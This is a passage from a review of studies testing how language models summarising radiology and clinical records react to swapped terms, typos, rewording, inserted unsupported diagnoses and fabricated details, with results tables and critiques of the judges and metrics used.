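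Similarly, when "marked" replaces "mild", the model has no access to the original word. It either keeps or drops "marked" when it simplifies the text, and it would probably have dropped "mild" about as often. The substitution makes the loss easy to detect, so the study mostly measures which kinds of words the model keeps.

These percentages combine all three levels of substitution, but the case of most interest here is a single changed word. The supplement compares the levels using odds ratios averaged over the six models. Applied to GPT-5-mini's totals, these ratios imply that roughly two-thirds of its summaries reflected a single substitution at least partly, and about half reflected it fully. The estimate is rough because the effect of the level differed between models. The same calculation implies that about a third of summaries fully reflected the substitutions at level 3. That share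 would surely be lower if the judge had required all of up to sixteen changes to appear, so the judge seems to have given a score of 2 based on its overall impression of the summary.

### Which words disappear

The researchers also counted how often each kind of substitution failed to show up in the summary.

| Category of term | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
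| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Pathology | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The models usually preserve disease terms, but they lose the words that qualify them two to three times as often. Some words had much higher miss rates, with GPT-5-mini missing 52% of the substitutions involving "suspicious" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missing 59%. In a radiology report, "suspicious" usually means that a finding might be cancer, so losing it could remove the patient's reason to come back. The result for "suspicious" is based on only 46 cases, and the true rate for GPT-5-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. GPT-5-mini also missed 43% of substitutions involving "low", 27% involving "adjacent" and 24% involving "substantial".

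The miss counts depend on the judge, GPT-5, which listed the changes it found between each pair of summaries. A program then checked whether each true substitution appeared in that list, allowing for plurals and similar variants. This can overstate the misses. If the edit was "mild" to "severe" and the judge wrote "slight to serious", the program would count a miss even though the change appeared in the summary. It can also understate them, because the judge was instructed to compare the summary with the known substitutions and may have copied some into its list without finding them in the summary. The estimate above, that GPT-5-mini missed about a third of lone substitutions entirely, is higher than its miss rate in any category. Either the averaged odds ratios fit this model badly or the scores and the lists measure somewhat different things.

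The scoring rules accept a phrase such as "mild enlargement" in place of an exact measurement. This is sensible for a patient's summary, but the same phrase can fit both the original measurement and the altered one.

### Following the edit and being right

A summary that misses an edit may still describe the patient correctly. If the lymph nodes in the first supplementary case were mildly enlarged, Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary is incomplete but correct. In the second case, Llama 3.3 received full marks for a summary that told a patient with clots in both lungs that the clots were in only one lung.

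A summary that faithfully reflects an edited report also repeats the error, so a higher faithfulness score here means that a changed word is more likely to change the medical conclusion. GPT-5-mini, the most faithful model in the study, at least partly reflected the substitutions about 82% of the time. When the edit replaced one disease with another, its summaries reflected the new disease about 92% of the time.

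The scoring also gives no credit to a model that flags problems in its input. Level 3 must have produced some self-contradictory impressions, and a careful system might have pointed this out. The judge might well have counted such a remark as a hallucination.

### Added material and the missing baseline

To find out what the hallucinations consisted of, the researchers turned to 105 summaries that two resident radiologists had also rated. GPT-5-mini had written all of them, using the single-sentence prompt. At least two of the three raters (the radiologists and GPT-5) flagged a hallucination in 66. The researchers found 100 separate hallucinations in these 66 summaries:

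| Type of added material | Number |
|---|---|
| Follow-up recommendations | 45 |
| Reasoning | 15 |
| Expressions of certainty | 12 |
| Details | 11 |
| Descriptors | 9 |
| Locations | 6 |
| Diseases | 2 |
| Anatomy | 0 |

Models most often added advice, such as a suggestion to see a doctor or have another scan, and seldom invented a disease. A patient may find this advice useful, but it appears to come from the radiologist and can cause unnecessary tests.

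The 66 flagged summaries are 63% of the sample of 105. In the main experiment, with the same prompt, GPT-5 found hallucinations in only 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries after substitution and 18% after removal. The mix of edits in the sample probably can't explain the difference, because the averaged odds ratios imply a rate of roughly 37% even for the heaviest substitutions. The judge's design is a more likely explanation. The judge is instructed to rely on lists of findings that have fields for the condition, location, severity, certainty and any differential diagnosis, but none for recommendations. Hallucinated recommendations, the most common type, may therefore have been left out before scoring, in which case the published rates are too low.

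It is also unclear how much the edits contributed to the hallucinations, because neither the paper nor its supplement gives a hallucination rate for unedited impressions. The researchers could have measured this rate, since every pair includes a summary of the original impression, but they used those summaries only for comparison. The judge counts only material that is absent from all three other texts, including the summary of the original. Under this rule, it must ignore unsupported advice that a model adds to both summaries.

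Other studies report how often models make errors when simplifying unedited reports. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, pooled 13 studies and found an error of any kind in 7.2% of simplified reports. Two studies recorded clinically significant errors, in 0.9% of reports. Nearly all the studies in the review used OpenAI's models, mostly GPT-4 or older. Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, had two radiology fellows rate five models' summaries of 100 unedited reports. The share rated accurate ranged from 81% for Llama 3.1 to 98% for GPT-4. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, physicians considered 10.5% of the simplified reports potentially misleading.

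All of these rates except Llama 3.1's are well below 28%, but the differences don't measure the effect of the edits because the reviewers in these studies used different criteria. Many may have accepted a suggestion to consult a doctor, which Paschali and colleagues would count as a hallucination. The best evidence of the edits' effect comes from within the experiment, where the odds of a hallucination were 1.86 times as high at level 3 as at level 1, so more substitutions did lead to more added material. This may only mean that models fill in more when the text makes less sense.

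### How reliable the scores are

Paschali and colleagues measured the moderate agreement between GPT-5 and the radiologists with the macro-F1 score:

macro-F1 = (1/n) Σᵢ 2 · both(i) / (first(i) + second(i))

Here n is the number of possible labels, both(i) is the number of summaries to which both raters gave label i, and first(i) and second(i) are the numbers to which the first and second raters gave it. Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that random labelling has an expected score of at most 1/n, which is 0.50 for a yes-or-no label and 0.33 for a label with three values.

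Suppose two raters each call 70 of 100 summaries faithful at random. We would expect them to agree on "faithful" for 49 summaries and on "unfaithful" for 9, so they agree on 58 of the 100 by chance alone. The two terms are then 98/140 = 0.70 for "faithful" and 18/60 = 0.30 for "unfaithful", and their average is 0.50.

| Score | Highest expected by chance | GPT-5 with each radiologist | The two radiologists |
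|---|---|---|---|
| Factual faithfulness | 0.50 | 0.52, 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Certainty fidelity | 0.50 | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hallucination | 0.50 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity to changes | 0.33 | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.61 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Agreement on sensitivity is clearly better than chance, but agreement on the other three scores is hard to distinguish from chance, even between the radiologists. The overall averages of 0.53 to 0.56 do not show this difference. The results on whether edits came through are therefore better supported than the faithfulness and hallucination rates.

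The poor agreement may be partly because GPT-5-mini was the best of the six models. Its summaries probably contained few clear failures of faithfulness, so a handful of disagreements could change the score a lot. Raters might agree better about the cruder mistakes of a small model. Disagreement is also common in this kind of work. The fellows in the study by Tasneem and colleagues had seven and eight years of experience, yet their ratings on individual criteria had correlations between −0.17 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model judges in that study were stricter than the fellows about accuracy, whereas hallucination rates in the reader study by Paschali and colleagues suggest that people were stricter than the model.

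Model judges can also overlook small changes in wording. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), language models rated the similarity of two reports that differed by one negation. They still gave a score of at least 8 out of 10 when "back muscle spasm" was changed to "no back muscle spasm". GPT-5 is newer, and its two-step procedure should help because the first step records "no evidence" as a separate value.

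The ranking of the models is less certain than the researchers suggest. They repeated the scoring with MedGemma as judge and described the rankings as consistent, with MedGemma only marginally favouring its own summaries. But MedGemma's scores put MedGemma itself first for faithfulness and certainty, and Qwen 3 among the three most faithful models. By GPT-5's scores, Qwen 3's odds of a faithful summary were a tenth of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5's ranking deserves more weight because its scores agreed better with the radiologists', but the model it ranked first, GPT-5-mini, comes from the same developer and model family. The pattern across categories was more consistent between the two judges. With both, descriptors, anatomy and certainty were among the most frequently missed and diseases among the least.

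Finally, each model summarised each text only once, so the study does not show how many of the differences between the paired summaries are due to chance. Some must be, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, at 1.0 for the commercial models and 0.8 for the others. At these settings, a model can write two noticeably different summaries of the same impression. A recommendation that appears in only one of the paired summaries could therefore come from the edit or from random sampling.

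### Newer models

The researchers ran the models between June and November 2025, and the commercial ones are now being retired. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as replacements. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is its replacement. The published percentages describe models that few hospitals would choose today, and newer models may well keep more of the qualifying words. The gap between how often models keep diseases and how often they keep the qualifiers is more likely to persist than the exact rates, because shortening and simplifying a text usually means keeping the nouns and dropping the modifiers.

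The dictionary and code are public, so other researchers can run the same edits on current models. They would need several summaries of each edited and unedited impression, because the output varies randomly between runs. Anthropic no longer accepts a temperature setting for recent Claude models, so researchers cannot lower it to reduce this randomness.

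## Experiments with typos and rewording that keep the meaning

Unlike the term swaps by Paschali and colleagues, most edits in these experiments change only the wording, so the content of the output should stay the same. Most of the experiments score answers to questions, such as a multiple-choice letter, a yes or no, or a piece of advice, and few score a written report or summary.

### Typos, homophones and missing words

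Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, an older model trained on biomedical text. Only one of their three tasks involved clinical records, and in it GPT and Llama answered questions about discharge summaries. In the other two, all three models sorted medical abstracts by disease and judged the sentiment of tweets. The researchers made three kinds of edit, each at three levels:

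- **Typos** affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the characters.
- **Homophones**, such as "decease" for "disease", replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the words.
- **Redaction** removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the words.

Redaction does not preserve meaning. In the paper's example, "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the whites of the eyes) becomes "scleral", which no longer names a symptom. Typos in half the characters would also make many words unreadable, but a reader can usually work out a homophone from context.

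The paper groups its results into bands and gives no average drop per edit type. "Stable" means a loss of less than 5%, "decrease" 5% to 50%, and "catastrophic" more than 50%. Each row below covers 24 combinations of model, task and level.

| Edit | Improved | Stable | Decrease | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

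The models therefore handled most typos and homophones well. The paper's headline figure is that performance held or improved in 151 of 270 cases, but this is less informative because it counts each combination three or four times, once per metric.

Some of the improvements are also misleading. The correct label for one abstract about gallbladder cancer was "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour). When the researchers garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the expected label and its score rose, although the garbling had hidden the most important fact in the text.

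For the discharge summaries, Joshi and colleagues used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer that wrongly dropped "no" would keep nearly all of its score, so the stable results on this task are weak evidence that the answers stayed clinically correct.

### Tone, formatting and treatment advice

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med on edited patient messages, using 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. The nine edits changed or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, or altered the formatting with typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks or a change of letter case. A small Llama model then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or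 get a test or other resource.

Because a model's advice can differ between two runs on the same message, the researchers measured that variation and subtracted it. The remaining changes in advice about managing at home were as follows:

| Edit | Extra changes in advice (percentage points) | Extra errors towards less care (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
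| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The last column counts cases in which the model switched to home management although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care. Advice on whether to see a clinician changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, seven of the edits each lowered accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points. Accuracy fell by about as much in a version of that test where the models diagnosed from GPT-4's summary of a conversation with the patient, but the researchers did not score the summaries.

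Some of these edits may be relevant to care. One example swaps the gender of a 21-year-old who had a first seizure, but a doctor would want to rule out pregnancy if the patient were a woman. A patient's statement "I think I've developed a rash" is also weaker evidence than "I've developed a rash". Typos and changes to spacing or letter case are cleaner tests because they are less likely to change the clinical meaning.

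Even there, the size of the effect is uncertain. The published example of extra spaces also has the word "male" in the middle of sentences, possibly because of a typesetting fault. If the models received that text, the edit added false information about a female patient. The researchers also repeated the experiment at temperature 0, where a model's output should barely vary. Their table lists a 24% rate of change for unedited messages and 24.8% or less for typos, but the accompanying text says the baseline was assumed to be zero. If the table's baseline is right, typos had almost no effect in that experiment.

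### Rephrased exam questions

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful check that rewording preserved meaning. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reordering the sentence. Three language-inference models, which judge whether one text follows from another, compared each version with the original. A version passed if at least two models found that each text implied the other. This two-way test avoids the weakness of similarity measures, which might accept "denies chest pain" as a version of "has chest pain". Two language models and a clinician reviewed the 1,776 versions that passed, and 1,761 remained.

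The study's main measure is the share of rewordings that change a model's answer. For an original question p with n verified rewordings p₁ to pₙ, it is

MVS(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ 𝕀[M(p) ≠ M(pᵢ)]

where M is the model's answer and 𝕀 marks a change, as in LAPD's flip rate. A second measure, worst-case instability, is 1 for a question if the model answers at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly. If a model is right on the original and on eight of nine rewordings, MVS is 0.11 and the worst-case measure is 1.

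Across 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer, and 15% to 37% of questions switched between right and wrong. The researchers always took the answer letter with the highest probability, so random sampling did not cause these changes. Rephrasing the question itself and switching from clinical to everyday language changed the most answers, while abbreviations and changes between active and passive voice changed fewer.

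Like a low flip rate, a low worst-case score can be misleading, because a model that gets every version of a question wrong counts as perfectly stable. The lowest score, 15%, belonged to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered only 29% of those questions correctly in their original wording. Compression also affected the results for some models. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 changed its answer for 3% of rewordings at full precision and 7% in the compressed form used in the main experiment.

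In a smaller solo study, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) replaced terms or changed the sentence structure in 100 exam questions and tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% after word changes and to 93–95% after structural ones. The warning in the abstract about harmful and unpredictable outputs is much stronger than a fall of a few points supports. Some of the fall may also be a reasonable response to a changed question, because the study's list of synonyms replaces "auscultation" (listening to the chest) with "stethoscope" (the instrument).

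Average accuracy can hide this kind of instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reworded questions about pathology slides for four models and found no detectable change in accuracy, although 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Some wrong answers became right, and a similar number of right answers became wrong.

### Rephrased questions about scans

Answering questions about a scan is closer to report generation, since the model must interpret an image while text influences the interpretation. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?", which should always get the same answer but sometimes do not. The researchers examined 158 cases where rewording changed MedGemma's answer and found an internal feature that responded to how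 formal the question was. Altering this feature shifted the balance between "yes" and "no", so style seems to affect the answer directly in that model.

*PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of rephrased questions, found that the rate at which models changed their answers differed 11-fold between models. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, retrained a few layers of MedGemma on 2,000 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, rewarding both correct and consistent answers. On PadChest, a chest X-ray dataset not used for this retraining, the rate of changed answers when questions were reworded fell from 74% to 13%, and accuracy rose.

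They also found that answers changed more often when the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" were close together. Entropy, their measure of this uncertainty, separated stable from unstable questions with a score of 0.823, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the earlier point that a small edit matters most when the leading options are nearly tied, and suggests that software could flag such answers for review without testing rewordings.

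Rewording can also change which side of the body a model names. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), models described lesions on MRI scans as left, right or bilateral. Rephrasing the prompt changed the location in 9% to 15% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL. It did so in 57% of cases for MedGemma on one type of scan, although MedGemma's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 cases. Reversing the order of the images, which should not affect the location either, changed GPT-5.4's answer more often than rephrasing did, in 22% to 28% of cases.

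Strong models are much steadier on some other tasks. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between differently worded prompts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With several pieces of patient history in the prompts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947. In a simpler setting, two weaker models, LLaVA 1.5 and Janus-Pro, scored 0.391 and 0.046. The high scores do not contradict the MRI results, because a model that gives the same decision across prompts may still name a different side when asked again.

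*U2-BENCH* (2025) tested the effect of naming the body part in an ultrasound prompt ("a breast ultrasound image" instead of "an ultrasound image"). On 521 breast and thyroid studies, this significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Pro. The researchers ran each prompt five times and took the majority answer to reduce the influence of chance. However, the extra word gives the model information that should improve its answers, so the result is not evidence of fragility.

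### Whether medical training helps

Medical training does not reliably make models more stable. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven medical models with general models of the same family and size on two datasets. Only one of the 14 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the share of changed answers, about what chance would produce, and there the medical model was worse. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) reports that medical training did not remove vision-language models' sensitivity to prompts and sometimes increased it. Reversing the order of the answer options changed scores by up to 20 points.

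Of the models Joshi and colleagues tested, only BlueBERT had no catastrophic drops. They trained it on thousands of examples of each task but gave GPT and Llama five examples in the prompt. BlueBERT's advantage may come from training on the task rather than from its medical training, much as MedGemma improved when Sadanandan and Behzadan trained it for consistency.

### Cleaning the text before the model answers

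Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, tried to correct noisy questions without retraining the model. Ten pairs of copies of the same model work in parallel. In each pair, one copy removes noise from the question and the other checks whether any remains. Another copy, which also sees the image, chooses the best version, and a final copy checks that it is a coherent sentence. The process runs twice, so each question needs at least 40 calls to the model.

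The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL, which answered 75.1% of the yes-or-no and other closed questions correctly when the text was clean.

| Noise in the question | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted characters | 70.6% | 73.3% | 2.7 |
| Added characters | 73.3% | 73.4% | 0.2 |
| Swapped characters | 69.7% | 69.9% | 0.2 |
| Replaced characters | 70.5% | 71.6% | 1.1 |
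| Unrelated sentences | 58.1% | 70.9% | 12.7 |

The dataset has about 540 closed questions, so the two smallest gains amount to one extra correct answer each. The method is mainly useful for removing irrelevant sentences, which did far more damage than typos. The researchers also tested other models on a mixture of typos, and GPT-5-mini lost only 2.5 points without any cleaning.

Using such a method on clinical documents would carry risks that these tests do not measure. A cleaning step could turn a rare but correct term into a common one, or a misspelled term into the wrong one. Since one copy of the model chooses the version that best fits the image, the method might also change left to right, or right to left, in an earlier report without flagging the change. A radiologist would need to see the conflict between the report and the image, even if the model had chosen correctly.

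### From answers to reports and summaries

The percentages above can't be applied directly to reports and summaries. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, but a report contains many statements, any of which could change. If a report had five statements and each had an independent 10% chance of changing, at least one would change in 41% of reports. Summaries may be more stable than this suggests because the model can copy the diagnosis from its source instead of working it out, but their stability has to be measured on summaries.

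*MedFM-Robust* (2026) comes closer by scoring generated text. Five vision-language models wrote captions for medical images that the researchers had degraded, for example by blurring them. The captions lost less than 0.025 on BLEU, which measures shared short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. This small drop doesn't show that the models withstand token edits, because the experiment left the text input unchanged and a single changed word barely affects BLEU or ROUGE.

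The link between near-ties and changed answers probably holds for generated reports too, and the MRI results make left-right errors a particular concern for image-to-report models. Researchers could test this directly by rewording the reason for the scan or the findings, generating several reports from both the original and each reworded version, and comparing the diagnoses, sides, severities and degrees of certainty.

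## Experiments that add an unsupported diagnosis to a patient's record

An edit can also add a diagnosis that nobody has made, rather than replace, remove or reword existing text as in the experiments so far. Clinicians often write that a condition is "possible" or "cannot be excluded", and an AI documentation tool can produce the same phrase without good reason. Liu and colleagues define a diagnostic overcall as an unconfirmed diagnosis that AI writes into a record and a clinician would have left out. In their example, a clinician writes "local recurrence unlikely" about a cancer patient only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model could take the phrase to mean that the team is actively considering a recurrence. The researchers tested whether an overcall in one note carries over into the hospital course that another model writes later.

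### The edit and its control

The researchers used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records that predates AI documentation. The patients' main diagnoses were circulatory, respiratory or infectious diseases, and every record already contained at least three hedged findings. From each record, they chose one paragraph of 25 to 400 words from a physician's or nurse's note.

They then added diagnoses that appeared in neither the billing codes nor the text of the record. A "related" diagnosis occurred in at least 10% of admissions with the same main diagnosis, and at least twice as often as in admissions overall. An "unrelated" diagnosis occurred in fewer than 2% of admissions with the same main diagnosis, and less than half as often as in admissions overall.

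The language model Qwen3.8-27B made the edit in two steps. It first rephrased the paragraph, keeping every finding and its degree of certainty. It then added the new diagnosis to the rephrased paragraph as something the team suspected or could not exclude, with instructions to change nothing else. The record with the rephrased paragraph is the control, and the record with the added diagnosis is the edited version. Comparing the edited record with the original would not have shown whether the new wording or the new diagnosis caused a difference.

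The wording alone probably matters little. In another experiment in the same paper, Qwen rewrote notes that the researchers had copied from elsewhere in the record. This changed the average word overlap between the generated hospital courses and those written by clinicians by at most 0.07 points out of 100.

Finally, other models, which the study calls readers, wrote the hospital course from the whole record. They had instructions to write only from the notes, add no diagnoses and hedge any finding the way the notes did.

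### The propagation rate

Qwen also acted as the judge. It saw the two hospital courses for each admission in random order and decided whether each one presented the added diagnosis as confirmed, presented it as possible or did not mention it. For the first two answers it had to quote the words that named the condition, and a program checked the quotation. The propagation rate is

π = (1/N) Σᵢ m(eᵢ) · [1 − m(cᵢ)]

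where N is the number of admissions, eᵢ the edited record and cᵢ the control. The value of m is 1 if the hospital course written from that record mentions the diagnosis as confirmed or possible, and 0 if not. Each admission therefore counts only if the diagnosis appears after the edit and does not appear in the control.

Here is a made-up count for 200 admissions:

| | Control summary mentions the diagnosis | Control summary does not |
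|---|---|---|
| **Edited record's summary mentions it** | 3 | 37 |
| **Edited record's summary does not** | 2 | 158 |

The rate is 37/200, or 18.5%. The three admissions in which both summaries mention the diagnosis do not count, because the model wrote it without the edit. The formula also leaves out the two admissions in which only the control mentions it. Subtracting these two from the 37 would give 17.5%, a fairer estimate if some mentions arise by chance, as they can at the main reader's temperature of 1.0. Chance mentions should be rare, though, since a model would have to produce a diagnosis that the record does not contain.

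### How often the diagnosis reached the hospital course

The table gives the results for all six readers that the researchers tested with overcalls. Each reader's results are based on 171 to 179 related and 243 to 252 unrelated insertions. The last column is the judge's average rating, from 1 to 5, of each reader's accuracy on the original records.

| Reader | Related diagnoses | Unrelated diagnoses | Accuracy on original records |
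|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

By the main judge's assessment, about a quarter of the related diagnoses and a sixth of the unrelated ones reached the hospital course. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that a diagnosis spreads more easily when it fits the patient. The rates were nearly the same with a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B (23.8% and 15.6%).

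The two most accurate models passed on the most overcalls, and the least accurate passed on the fewest. A model that captures more of a record's real content may also capture more of its errors, as GPT-5-mini did in the term-swap experiment by Paschali and colleagues. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, with the third-highest accuracy and one of the lowest propagation rates.

The rates also depended on which model wrote the overcalls. When Nemotron replaced Qwen as the editor, the main reader passed on only 10.2% of related and 8.3% of unrelated diagnoses. Nemotron's edits were shorter, with a median of five or six added words against 16 for Qwen. Among Nemotron's edits of one to six words, 6.6% propagated. For edits of 7 to 12 words, the two editors' rates were almost equal, at 13.5% and 14.3%. The groups are small, and Liu and colleagues call edit length a suggestive explanation for the difference.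 If it is right, 6.6% is the best estimate for an edit of a few tokens, and 24.6% applies to edits closer in length to an added sentence.

### Whether "possible" stays possible

The readers almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility. For each reader, at most 0.6% of pairs contained a summary that stated it as confirmed. The instruction to preserve hedges is probably part of the reason.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested the effect of telling models to preserve uncertain statements, using 1,200 hospital, radiology and pathology texts. They used rules to find 9,184 conditions qualified by a phrase such as "likely" or "cannot exclude". Three models then summarised each text for a clinician taking over the patient's care, or rewrote it for the patient. With a basic prompt, the models stated 38–45% of the conditions they mentioned as definite. When the prompt included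 the instruction, this fell to 24–29% in the clinician summaries and 34–40% in the patient versions.

The instruction therefore explains some of the gap between the two studies, but 24% is still far above 0.6%. Du and colleagues' counting method may explain some of the rest. More than a third of their phrases were plain negations such as "no" and "denies", so the figures do not describe hedges alone. Their program also looked for the condition anywhere in the output. If a patient arrived with "possible pneumonia" and a later test confirmed it, the program could count a correct summary that stated "pneumonia" as a distortion. The overcalls were not confirmed later in this way, because the researchers chose conditions that the record never mentioned.

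### Why the quality scores barely moved

Liu and colleagues also scored each hospital course as a whole against the one the patient's clinician had written, using two measures of text similarity and the judge's ratings of accuracy, coverage and overall usefulness. Across all models and both types of diagnosis, only two of 70 comparisons between edited and control records showed a statistically significant difference, each about a quarter of a point out of 100 in word overlap. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results.

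Whole-document scores tend to miss small errors, and the judge's instructions made this one especially easy to miss. The judge was instructed not to count a detail as an error merely because the clinician's version omitted it, unless the detail contradicted that version or was clearly implausible. This rule is sensible for judging summaries, since no reference includes everything, but it also allows almost any plausible but unsupported diagnosis.

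### What the clinician found

A clinician among the authors reviewed 24 pairs of hospital courses from the main reader without knowing which came from the edited record or how the judge had labelled them. The clinician and the judge agreed on 22 pairs about whether the diagnosis had propagated (kappa 0.83). The judge found all ten propagations that the clinician found and two more. In one of those two, the clinician thought the control summary already mentioned the condition.

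The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 insertions to be genuine overcalls, meaning open possibilities that the record did not support. Most of the others were reasonable given the rest of the record, so a hospital course that repeated them would not necessarily have been wrong. These were probably inserted because the method for choosing diagnoses searched the record for each billing code's official title and a list of synonyms, and could miss a condition that the notes described in other words. About 95% of Qwen's edits copied the billing title word for word, which clinicians rarely do, so the inserted text may have stood out more than a real overcall would.

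Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls propagated, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The researchers had deliberately filled half the sample with pairs in which the judge had found propagation, so seven in 14 isn't an estimate of the propagation rate. Of the 12 pairs the judge flagged, seven contained a genuine overcall. If that share held for the main experiment, the rates of 24.6% and 16.1% would fall to about 14% and 9%. Twelve pairs and one reviewer are too few to rely on those adjusted rates, but the original rates probably overstate how often a truly unsupported diagnosis propagated.

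### Invented details in clinical vignettes

In an earlier study, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote short descriptions of imaginary patients and put one made-up term in each, such as the name of a disease, symptom or test. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes two rounds of testing, one without guidance and another with a single-line warning to the model that the information might be inaccurate.

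The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the fictional detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A response passed if it expressed doubt, flagged a possible error or left the detail out. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports the results for 300 vignettes and six models:

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
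|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o (the best) | 53% | 23% |
| Distilled DeepSeek (the worst) | over 80% | not reported |

Lowering the temperature made no real difference, so random variation in word choice does not explain why the models accepted the fictional details. The warning cut GPT-4o's rate by more than half but the average rate by only a third, so most of the other models benefited much less.

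A newer model did worse without the warning and better with it. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs without a warning prompt and 7.67% with one. Since every case contained a fabricated detail, the results do not show whether the warning also made GPT-5 doubt real but rare diseases. A summariser would also be dangerous if it left out a patient's rare disease because the name looked invented.

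### Plausible hedges and invented facts

A model can recognise a made-up disease from medical knowledge alone, but "possible heart failure" is harder to catch because heart failure is common and the hedge is ordinary clinical language. Only the patient's record can show whether anyone had grounds for suspecting it. A general warning that the input may contain errors would therefore probably help much less against an overcall, although neither group tested that.

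The two designs also score the same behaviour differently. A summary that repeats an unfounded "possible heart failure" from a note is faithful to the note but not true of the patient, and the readers were instructed to keep such hedges. A model that left out every hedge with thin support would avoid overcalls, but it might also drop a real suspicion of cancer that one doctor had recorded once. The overcall experiment had no comparison group of genuine suspicions, so a low propagation rate could mean either good judgement or careless omission. In the study by Du and colleagues, models prompted to preserve hedges kept 59% to 68% of the marked conditions in clinician summaries, well above the rate for overcalls. Their texts averaged 572 words, however, so there was less to omit than in a full hospital record.

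Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later study, between the two designs, that added one fabricated recommendation to real discharge summaries. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), 20 models accepted false claims in almost 47% of cases when the claim appeared in a hospital note but only 9% when it came from Reddit. Many of the Reddit claims were common health myths, which models may have seen debunked in training, so the setting may not account for the whole difference. The false recommendations were general medical advice, which a model can check against its training, and at least some prompts asked directly whether the advice was correct, which a request for a summary does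 not do.

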